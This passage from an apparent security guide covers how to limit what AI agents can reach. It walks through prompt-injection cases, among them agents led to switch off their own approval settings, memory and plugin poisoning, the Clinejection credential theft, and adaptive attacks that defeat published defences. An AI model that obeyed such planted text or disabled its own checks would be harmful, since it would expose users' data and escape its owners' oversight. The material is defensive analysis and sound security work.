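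The guide briefly applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the company has 40,000 cases on file and is choosing between three ways to set up the agent.

| | Reads every case and sends its own replies | Reads every case, but an employee approves each reply | Reads only the open case, an employee approves each reply, and no other route leads out |
|---|---|---|---|
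| Reachable surface | 40,000 cases and any email address | 40,000 cases and, after approval, any email address | One case and, after approval, that customer's address |
| Effective blast radius | Disclosure of any case, and false promises to customers | Whatever the employee overlooks, plus anything that leaves by another route | A bad reply to one customer, if the employee overlooks it |
| Maximum completed effect | The agent emails thousands of customers' records to a stranger | The agent puts other customers' records in a draft; if it can also open web pages, it can disclose them | The agent writes a misleading draft |

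Approval greatly reduces the maximum completed effect in the second column, as long as email is the only way to send data out. It hardly changes the reachable surface. OpenAI makes the same point in an example where approving the final message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or stop them from leaving by another permitted path. The third column therefore limits both what the agent reads and where it can send it.

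The guide doesn't give units or a formula for blast radius, so two people could reasonably disagree about how large it is for the same agent. The maximum completed effect is easier to determine, but it depends on what counts as an independent decision. For example, the agent Ash asked a non-owner to confirm her own request, and her answer was not independent. It is unclear whether approval by a second model counts as independent if that model has read the same planted text.

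It is hard to list everything an agent with a shell can reach, because the list includes every credential on the machine and everything those credentials give access to. It is safer to assume the agent can reach whatever the user's account can, except what a tested control blocks, than to infer its access from its job description.

### Why its own settings are a special case

The effective blast radius includes only harm that gets past the controls, so it is accurate only if the controls stay in place. If the agent can edit the file that defines them, a manipulated agent can remove them and then do what they would have blocked.

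Suppose a check stops nine out of ten harmful actions, and an attack needs five of them in a row. If the check worked independently each time, the attack would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. If the agent could switch off the check with a single action, the attacker would only have to get that action past it, and would succeed once in ten attempts. The first figure is too low, because wording that gets past a real check once will probably do so again. The second doesn't assume independence, because only one action has to get past the check.

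#### The Copilot approval setting

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, had this weakness in 2025. In the editor Visual Studio Code, Copilot normally asked the user before running a shell command. An experimental setting, which could be set in a file inside the project folder, turned off these requests. Copilot could also write to files in that folder and save the changes directly to disk without asking.

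The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in *GitHub Copilot: Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025) that planted text could lead Copilot to turn on the setting and then run commands on the developer's machine. This was possible because Copilot could write to files in the project folder without the developer's approval. Nobody had decided that Copilot should approve its own commands, just as nobody at Tymshare had decided that the compiler should write to the billing file. In both cases, a broad permission covered a sensitive file because of where the file was stored.

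Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-53773) in August 2025. Rehberger recommended that an agent not be able to change its own configuration without the user's approval, and Visual Studio Code has since added a confirmation step before its agent edits sensitive files.

#### Other ways to the same result

Besides approval settings, other configuration files can widen an agent's powers. In *It's not a bug, it's spec*, Kwon describes planted text that gets an agent to rewrite the file listing its MCP servers, the programs that supply its tools. An entry in this file can start a program, so whoever controls the file can run code. According to Kwon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft declined to issue CVE numbers for their own tools because the change "requires explicit user permission". Kwon replies that in practice this permission often amounts to having installed the editor. Who is right depends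 on what each product asks the user and when, but in either case an owner can prevent the change by making the file unwritable.

Protecting a file by its name or folder may not be enough. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six coding assistants. It relies on symbolic links, file-system entries that look like ordinary files but point to another location. A malicious project could use one to lead the agent outside its workspace, which could give an attacker lasting access to the machine. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw critical or high-severity and fixed it, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A rule about where the agent may write has to apply to the file that would actually be changed.

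Importing a configuration can be as dangerous as editing one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* describes Paperclip, a platform for running whole companies of agents. By design, an agent's configuration could include a command that ran with the server's operating-system privileges. Only an installation's administrators could create a company directly, but Paperclip did not apply that rule to creating one by import. An outsider could therefore register, approve their own access and import an agent with a command of their choosing. The fix was to require administrator rights for such imports too.

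### OpenClaw and the agent that can edit itself

OpenClaw, the harness that the agents in the Discord experiment used, has a more basic form of the problem. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed its design and code as of February 2026 and found that it typically runs with all the rights of the user who started it. Its main session runs outside a sandbox by default, and the agent can reach its own program files and configuration. An indirect prompt injection could therefore lead the agent to alter either and turn off its security features one by one.

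They call this attack theoretical and do not report carrying it out. The closest practical evidence is that the impostor got Ash to delete its own tool settings, but he used a chat rather than a planted document, and Ash didn't rewrite its own code.

OpenClaw's defences include options to run tools and browsers in sandboxes, restrict who may message the agent, and scan skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. But its rules apply at four levels (the whole installation, the agent, the session and the tool), and the order of precedence among them is complicated. Eykholt and colleagues worry that users will write a rule that doesn't do what they intended, and that OpenClaw's automatic audit won't flag it because the rule is valid.

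Other OpenClaw flaws were ordinary programming errors that a patch can correct. Eykholt and colleagues consider self-modification different because it follows from the agent's power to act as the user, and they offer no patch for it. They recommend running any agent under an unprivileged account, with system-level rules that keep it away from unauthorised files even when it follows a malicious instruction. If the account can't write to the agent's program or configuration, the agent lacks the permission it needs to modify itself. A sandbox can also prevent self-modification if those files are outside the area where the agent can write.

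An owner who stops the assistant from changing its own set-up can no longer ask it to install a new skill or rely on it to repair a broken configuration at night. Many people chose OpenClaw because it could do such things.

### Memory and scheduled tasks

Most attacks on a chatbot end when the session closes, but an agent stores notes, files and plans for later use, so an attacker's influence can carry over into its next session. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes the typical route. A planted instruction enters the prompt, the agent turns it into a tool call, and the tool call leaves something in memory or the workspace that can spread to other systems.

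Memory poisoning means planting harmful or misleading content in an agent's memory. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) distinguish several forms in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*. An attacker may insert a rule into long-term memory, such as one saying that invoices from a certain supplier need no checking, or may tamper with a collection of documents that the agent searches for relevant passages. Either way, the harness later supplies the text as the agent's own background knowledge. By then the original email or web page may be gone, and a user who asks about an invoice has no reason to suspect that part of the answer comes from text an attacker planted months earlier.

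The problem is usually that the agent is allowed to save anything it reads as a lasting memory. If that permission were removed entirely, the agent would no longer be useful as a long-term assistant. OpenAI advises companies to isolate and review persistent context, and to verify that it can't silently redirect sensitive actions. In the invoice example, the payment system would still check every supplier, regardless of what the agent remembered.

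An attacker can rely more on a scheduled task, which runs at a set time, than on a poisoned memory, which has no effect until the agent retrieves it. Xu and Chen list two scheduling mechanisms in OpenClaw: the heartbeat, which wakes the agent at regular intervals, and cron, which starts jobs at set times. The attacker only has to get the agent to add a job once. The job then runs when nobody is watching, possibly with permissions the owner has granted since.

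Stopping the agent may therefore not end the attack. OpenAI's guide treats stopping a task and revoking its authority as separate operations, because an access token the agent has already passed to another service may remain valid after the agent stops. It also recommends reviewing lasting effects at the end of each task, which for a personal assistant means checking new memories, new scheduled jobs and changed files.

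Even if an agent has no memory or scheduler, the machine it runs on may keep files that the owner doesn't expect. On the agent-building platform that Eykholt and colleagues tested, files stayed in the containers' storage between sessions, so one user could have found another's files.

### Plugins and skills that change after review

Plugins are add-ons that can bundle skills with connections to tools, and users often install them from public marketplaces. A plugin usually gets whatever access the agent has. As the security company AIR explains in its September 2026 report *Plugin4Shell*, a malicious plugin doesn't need to break out of anything, because it starts with the access of the employee who runs the agent.

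Reviewing a plugin before installation helps only if the reviewed code is the code that runs. Marketplaces therefore pin a plugin to one version by recording its commit hash, a 40-character identifier for an exact snapshot of the code. Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the same request return different code, and the agent would still report the approved version.

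According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), the victim needn't click on anything because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and the flawed step runs again whenever the marketplace moves the pin to a newer version. The attacker must control the repository, either as the plugin's author or by taking it over. For every agent except Gemini CLI, the repository must also be on a host that allows a certain kind of misleading name, which GitHub forbids but Bitbucket and privately run servers allow.

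This was possible because the plugin could run as the user and the repository owner could change its code without a new review. The fix is small. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent has to compare the code it has fetched with the pin and abort if they differ. A marketplace can't do this for the agent, because the substitution takes place on the user's machine.

AIR told all four vendors in June, and they responded very differently.

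- Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) dates that release to 16 June and notes that its release notes don't mention the fix.
- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, whose public list of changes includes the new check.
- Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its own site blocks the misleading names, and the researchers' objection that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.
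- Google will not repair Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, and tells users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline refers to exposure, not actual attacks. The company also sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers. The evidence for the flaw is strong, however, because OpenAI's list of changes describes the missing check. According to Digital Matters, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the vendors had published an advisory as of 18 September. A company that relies on advisories to decide when to update could easily have missed the flaw.

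Taking control of a popular add-on seems feasible. AIR says a skill it built as an experiment spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also says it found 925 skills in use whose repositories had been open to hijacking or taken over, with 134,000 agents affected. Many honest skills are also badly made. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an audit of nearly 4,000 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, in which more than a third had at least one security flaw and 13.4% had a critical one. A Cisco study that Wang and colleagues cite found vulnerabilities in 26% of about 31,000 skills. These figures count flaws, so they don't show how many skills are malicious.

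Once a malicious skill is installed, the agent will probably follow it. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files, which succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% on Qwen Code. A day after Yang's team submitted its results, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for plugins. A shared format is convenient, but it also helps one bad plugin reach several vendors' agents.

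An update can make a plugin more dangerous without any deception. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action or a new destination. It recommends keeping the new action switched off until the person responsible has reviewed it. A company also needs to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories its pins point to.

### What the agent should never be able to write

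The cases above suggest a list of files and settings that the agent should not be able to reach. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance is similarly strict about configuration files, including those inside the project folder, and calls for the user to make any change by hand.

- Approval and permission settings, sandbox rules and lists of permitted commands or network addresses.
- The harness's program files, and any scripts it runs automatically before or after an action.
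- The list of MCP servers, the installed plugins and skills, and the pins and marketplace addresses from which they update.
- Standing instruction files, including the record of who the owner is. The agent can propose a change, which the owner then makes.
- Scheduled jobs, login scripts and anything else that starts a program without a fresh request.
- Stored credentials, user accounts and administrator rights.
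- Logs and backups, because an agent that can alter them can hide or prevent the repair of everything else.
- The same files for any other agent on the machine, since one agent could otherwise remove another's limits.

Memory can't go on the list if the agent is to remember anything. A workable compromise is to let the agent add entries, have the harness record the source of each one, and ensure that no entry can grant a permission or count as an approval.

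Marking these files read-only isn't enough if the agent runs as the user who owns them, because a file's owner can make it writable again. The protection has to come from a different account or from a sandbox that the agent can't configure. To test it, someone with the owner's full authority can ask the agent to change each item on the list. Every attempt should fail, even when the model tries to comply.

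## Which combinations of access are dangerous

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when one agent holds both. An agent that reads strangers' web pages has nothing to leak if it has no access to private data. Giving an agent private files is also unlikely to expose them if it never sees a stranger's text, because it is unlikely to meet an instruction to leak them. But if one agent does both and can also open any web address, the author of a page may be able to get the files through instructions in the page. An owner who has listed who can write to the agent and what it can reach still has to check how those permissions combine.

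### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three properties that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

The untrusted content brings the attacker's instruction to the model, the access provides something worth stealing, and the external communication delivers it. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails even if the model follows the instruction. Removing one therefore has a big advantage over filtering for planted instructions. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security.

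The ability to communicate is the easiest of the three to overlook. Even a web request that only loads an image can carry data out, and so can a link the user clicks.

By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of examples from real products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. But a vendor can only fix its own product. When a user connects tools from several vendors to one agent, only the user can notice the combination.

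Some products have all three properties from the start. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure* reports that Notion, a note-taking app, released agents in September 2025 that could read documents, search databases and visit websites. Within days, two researchers at the security start-up CodeIntegrity showed how to steal data with a PDF. *ASTELD* (2026) finds all three properties in OpenClaw and attributes them to its architecture, which doesn't separate the model from its tools.

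According to TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, some security analysts define the trifecta using properties other than Willison's, such as an agent's ability to change other systems or modify itself.

### Combinations that nobody chose

Few tools are dangerous in this way by themselves. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools from MCP servers and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the three capabilities needed for a theft, but only two had all three. Someone who reviews tools one at a time might approve all but those two, even though the others can be combined to provide all three capabilities.

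*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) gives an example reported by Snyk Labs. An agent has two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files, including files on the user's machine, into a simple text format. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and instructions hidden in the page lead the agent to read a local file with the converter and send the contents out over the network. Each call is valid on its own. The user agreed to a summary, but nobody asked them about opening local files or sending anything.

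A program can check for such combinations, but a list of permissions doesn't contain all the necessary information. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) checks for sets of skills that together can access credentials, read files and make outgoing connections. It leaves out exposure to untrusted content because that depends on what the agent reads while running. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar policy for an invented company, in which an agent that can read the database automatically loses permission to send external email or make web requests.

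Both checks work as if the agent will read something an attacker wrote. This is sensible for an agent that reads mail or the web, but they also block some harmless work, such as emailing a customer a copy of her own invoice.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft of data, and an agent can also delete files or change settings. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers those harms too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

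- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work without human approval or some other reliable check. Whether people are good at giving such approval is a separate question. The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes Chromium's older rule that code should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

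Meta explains the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message instructing Email-Bot to gather the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack can succeed. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the user gives up much more in some cases than in others.

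In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. It can't summarize mail from a new customer or a job applicant, which may be the mail the user most wants help with. Someone also has to maintain the list of senders, and a trusted friend may forward a stranger's text. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security practitioner's commentary on Meta's post, says the big problem is telling spam from private mail, because both arrive in the same inbox.

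The [AC] configuration removes the private data. Meta suggests running the bot in a test environment, where a planted instruction has no meaningful effect. A developer could use this setup to see how the bot handles hostile mail, but it can't help users with their own inboxes.

With [AB], the bot reads everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This probably inconveniences the user least. The summaries remain complete, though the user has to check each draft addressed to a stranger, and those replies can't go out while the user is asleep. A list of trusted recipients protects less well than checking drafts, because it won't prevent another possible attack that Meta mentions, phishing messages to the user's friends, if the friends are on it.

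Other examples from Meta narrow a property instead of removing it. A travel assistant that reads the web and has the user's details must ask the user before booking anything. It can open web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it composed, so it can't hide private details in an address. A research assistant that sends requests all over the web uses a browser without the user's logged-in sessions. For a coding agent that can change production systems, Meta proposes filtering everything it reads by author. mbgsec likes the first two ideas but expects the third to be very difficult, since most code changes aren't signed.

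### Switching during a session

An agent can move from one permitted pair to another. In Meta's example, it starts in [AC] on the internet, then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and removes its ability to communicate.

A one-way switch would suit a task from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, in which someone asks an agent to look up a software flaw on the internet and check whether the company's training pipeline uses the affected library. The agent may also have access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the company wants to keep secret. The agent first reads about the flaw, and the harness then cuts off its internet access before the agent opens the pipeline. An instruction planted in a web page may still influence the agent, but the agent can't send the weights out. The harness also has to block changes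 to the pipeline, because [C] includes changing state.

The agent can't safely switch back to internet access. Its prompt now contains both the outsider's text and the company's data, so restoring that access would give it all three parts of the dangerous combination. Closing the pipeline first wouldn't help, because whatever the agent has read there remains in the prompt.

To use the internet again, the agent needs a new session with a fresh context window, the text the model reads when it generates its next action. The new window contains neither the planted instruction nor the private data. This is why the rule counts properties over a whole session. If it counted them one action at a time, an agent could read a hostile page, open private files and then send an email, passing the check at every step.

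A new session is fresh only if nothing carries over from the old one. A note in memory, a file in a shared folder or a summary of the earlier session could contain the planted instruction. mbgsec asks whether [C] includes changes to the agent's own internal state, and considers the question crucial for agents that keep a persistent scratchpad. It is safer to assume that [C] includes these changes.

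*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) concludes that checking each session is necessary but not sufficient once several agents share a workspace. In its design, every file has two labels, one for how trustworthy its source is and one for how sensitive its contents are. The harness rejects a call that would combine sensitive data with network access or running a program, unless someone with authority has first had the sensitive parts removed. Because the labels are separate, a coding agent can continue ordinary work after reading an untrusted issue.

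### Objections and replies

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it added state changes to his trifecta. He noticed, however, that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of [A] and [C] as safe. An agent that reads hostile text [A] and can change things [C] may do harm even without access to private data, but he thought an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

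Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without [B] can freely write to and communicate with systems, but only ones that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's definition answers the objection, but it requires the owner to be sure, before running an agent in [AC], that nothing the agent can change matters. The reply also covers only harm to the user. An agent in this configuration could still send spam to other people, and Meta lists spam among the threats its rule doesn't cover.

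The same list includes hallucinations, excessive privileges and agents' own mistakes. Meta adds that a permitted design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, and that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule also does not prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. The assistant that recommended fixes based on misleading bug reports was vulnerable to this.

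In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Pillar Security researcher Ariel Fogel calls both the trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful heuristics for limiting the damage from an attack, but not complete defences. He says research has already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. This doesn't contradict Meta, which claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences. But an owner shouldn't assume that an agent is safe because it has only two of the properties.

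Many people also complain that the agents worth having need all three. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that practitioners want an agent to read their data, understand what is happening outside and act on it. He has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful. Meta partly agrees. It expects problems with background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective, and it is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them.

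The complaint holds for some jobs. An agent that answers strangers' emails from private files without supervision needs all three properties at once, and neither Meta nor McKerchar offers a configuration that makes it safe. But many tasks need the three properties only one after another, which a switch or a new session makes possible, and others need only a narrow form of one of them.

McKerchar writes that limiting an agent to a complete list of permitted outgoing addresses can avoid the trifecta altogether, but the agent then can't browse freely or call a new service until someone extends the list. He also acknowledges that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations and that no widely understood catastrophe has yet hit a large company.

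### Clinejection

One chain of failures did end in an unauthorised software release. Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers work on GitHub. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow, an automated job on GitHub's servers, in which Claude read each new issue and responded to it. Two first-hand accounts describe what followed. *Clinejection* is by Adnan Khan (2026), the researcher who found the flaw, and *Post-mortem*, by Rizwan (2026), is from Cline itself.

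Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. An outsider could therefore write a title that got Claude to run a program. When Khan tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on his own copy of the repository, it worked every time.

The workflow's permissions looked modest. It could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code, and the only secret it directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's service. Someone applying the Rule of Two to this list could easily have overlooked [B] and approved the workflow as [AC].

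The missing [B] came through a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later jobs. The triage workflow shared its cache with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline. Code running in the triage workflow could tamper with the files the nightly job would load, and the nightly job had the publishing credentials. The agent therefore had an indirect route to a sensitive system, though its own permissions didn't show it. This was the danger Willison's objection described. It also met Ayzenberg's definition of [B], but recognizing that required knowing to check the cache.

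Those credentials could also publish production versions. Khan explains that two of the marketplaces Cline used tie a credential to the publisher, so it covers everything that publisher releases. On npm, a registry for JavaScript software, the credential covered one package, but Cline used the same package for test and production versions. Cline's production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, but anyone who stole a credential could publish without using that workflow.

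Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach Cline, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him it had revoked them all.

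On 17 February someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Rizwan, the only functional change was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine, and the release was available for about eight hours. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start it (The Hacker News, 2026). Whoever published the release could have used the same token to distribute malware.

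Nobody has proved how the thief got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the triage workflow the most obvious route without claiming certainty. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite, and attributes the theft to a bug hunter who found Khan's test code before he published his report. The table assumes this was the route.

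| Grant or condition | What removing it would have done | Cost to Cline |
|---|---|---|
| The triage agent's shell access | An issue title could not have led Claude to run a program | Little, since triage mostly means reading and replying |
| Permission for any GitHub user to start the workflow | Outsiders could not have reached the agent | Most of the benefit, since many issues come from outsiders |
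| The nightly job's use of the shared cache | The attacker would have stayed inside the triage workflow | A few minutes per build |
| The test credentials' power over production releases | The thief could have published only test versions | Separate publisher accounts and package names |
| The exposed npm token's validity after 9 February | The release on 17 February would have failed | None |

Shell access is the first permission to remove. Removing it stops the attack at the first step, before the attacker reaches anything valuable, and the agent hardly needed it. Rizwan writes that giving shell access to a model that reads untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell. It also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials and replaced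 its long-lived npm tokens.

Removing an agent's shell access isn't always enough. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 AI-assisted components for GitHub workflows and describes two ways an outsider's text can do damage. The text can reach the agent's prompt, as it did at Cline, or it can influence the agent's output, which a later script uses. In the second case, the script may do the damage even if the agent has no tools. *GitInject* (2026) identifies two settings that determine whether an attacker can reach a credential: whether an earlier step leaves an access token in the agent's workspace, and which commands the agent may run.

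### Checking an office assistant

Suppose a small firm gives an AI office assistant eight access grants and no memory between sessions. The owner can mostly mark [B] and [C] by looking at what each tool does, but to mark [A] they have to ask who writes the data. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) classifies an email client's reading tools this way. It treats contacts and drafts as trusted because the client manages them internally, and messages and attachments as untrusted because outsiders may have written them.

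| Grant | Marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read incoming mail and attachments | A, B | Strangers write some of it, and much of it is private |
| Read contacts and the owner's drafts | B | Private, and normally not written by outsiders |
| Send mail to any address | C | Direct external communication |
| Read the calendar | A, B | Outsiders can send invitations with text of their choosing |
| Create events and invite guests | C | An invitation can carry data to an outsider |
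| Read staff documents | B | Private; also A if suppliers or customers can edit or upload them |
| Search the web and open pages | A, C | Strangers write the pages, and a request can carry data out |
| Look up and change customer records | B, C | A sensitive system that the agent can alter |

No single grant has all three marks, but 11 of the 28 possible pairs do. The obvious pair is reading mail and sending mail. Reading mail and opening web pages is another, so an owner who removed only the permission to send mail would leave the inbox exposed. Even the pair of staff documents and web search has all three.

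One redesign makes the assistant an [AB] agent that only prepares work. It reads mail, the calendar, contacts and documents, and can look up customer records but not change them. It drafts replies, invitations and record changes for the owner to check and carry out. The screen that shows its drafts must not load images from outside, because loading them could send private data out. The firm loses overnight replies and has to spend time reading drafts. It also loses web search once the assistant has opened anything private, though a one-way switch would let the assistant search before then. A stranger's email can still cause the assistant to write a misleading summary.

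The other redesign uses two agents with separate folders. An inside agent [BC] reads contacts, drafts and documents that only staff can edit, and it can send mail, invite guests and change records. An outside agent [AC] searches the web from a sandbox that contains nothing belonging to the firm. Neither agent reads incoming mail or the calendar. The owner must read those and type requests to the inside agent in their own words, because pasting in a stranger's message would give it [A] again. Passing it the outside agent's report would do the same, unless the harness accepts only values it can check, such as a date or a price.

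The drafting assistant is clearly better for a firm that mainly wants help with its inbox, since the two-agent design can't read the inbox. The two-agent design suits work that begins with the firm's own records. For example, it could send reminders for unpaid invoices overnight, while the drafting assistant would need someone there to approve them.

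## How often models obey planted instructions

Both redesigns stop the office assistant from doing some useful work. The firm could avoid that loss if the model reliably ignored strangers' instructions, so the owner needs an estimate of how often models follow them.

Developers report how often models obey planted instructions as an attack success rate. A tester sets up scenarios, each with an ordinary task for the agent, a place where an attacker could plant text, and a harmful action the attacker wants. The tester then runs the attacks and counts how often the agent takes that action. The rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can be very different.

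In July 2026 Anthropic published two success rates for planted instructions in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model). In a coding test, the instructions succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but because the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). The rate per attempt is more useful to an owner who expects an occasional stray attack, and the rate per scenario to one who expects a persistent attacker.

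### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

*Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a chart from Anthropic's launch of that model. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built from attacks that were entered in a public contest and had worked on several models. Narisetty and colleagues present these figures as coding results, but Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists coding separately, with much lower rates. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts, the coding rates were 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

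If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.047$, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is a little lower at ten and far lower at a hundred, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Once an attacker has broken the easy ones, more attempts at them don't raise the count, and more attempts at the hard ones rarely succeed.

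The published figures closely match a hypothetical case in which no attack works in 37% of the scenarios and each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success.

| Attempts | Published rate | Every scenario equally hard | 37% unbreakable, 7.5% per attempt in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Three figures aren't enough to prove this explanation. The "unbreakable" scenarios might be broken after a thousand attempts. The attacks may also be similar, so that when one fails, the next is more likely to fail too. But if the example is roughly right, an attacker with a hundred attempts almost always succeeds in some deployments and never in others. The 4.7% average doesn't describe either kind of deployment, and owners don't know which kind they have.

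The Opus 5 results contain a more extreme case. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attacks (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally hard, 200 attacks on each would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can also spread attempts over many. Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If an attack works 0.2% of the time, emailing it to 1,000 similar agents will take over two of them on average.

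Anthropic has retired the ART benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the ART figures are now mainly useful as a worked example.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can score well only because nobody has designed an attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

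The automated attacks all work in a loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores how well each one did, keeps the best, revises them and tries again. The defences were of four kinds: special wording in the prompt, extra training for the model, a separate detector that screens text, and a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Prompt Sandwiching, a defence based on wording, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a detector, did best among the defences against planted instructions, but the adapted attack still got past it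 71% of the time.

Persistence alone was usually enough for the automated attack to beat a defence called MELON, though knowing the design helped. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of planted text. The attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

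Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the humans as a group succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of them counted for the whole group.

The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power and sometimes access to a detector's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, however much effort it took. Some of the 12 defences were also meant to stop users from extracting forbidden text, which is a different problem from planted instructions. The results show that blocking nearly all old attacks is weak evidence that a defence is safe, but they don't show that an ordinary criminal would succeed 90% of the time.

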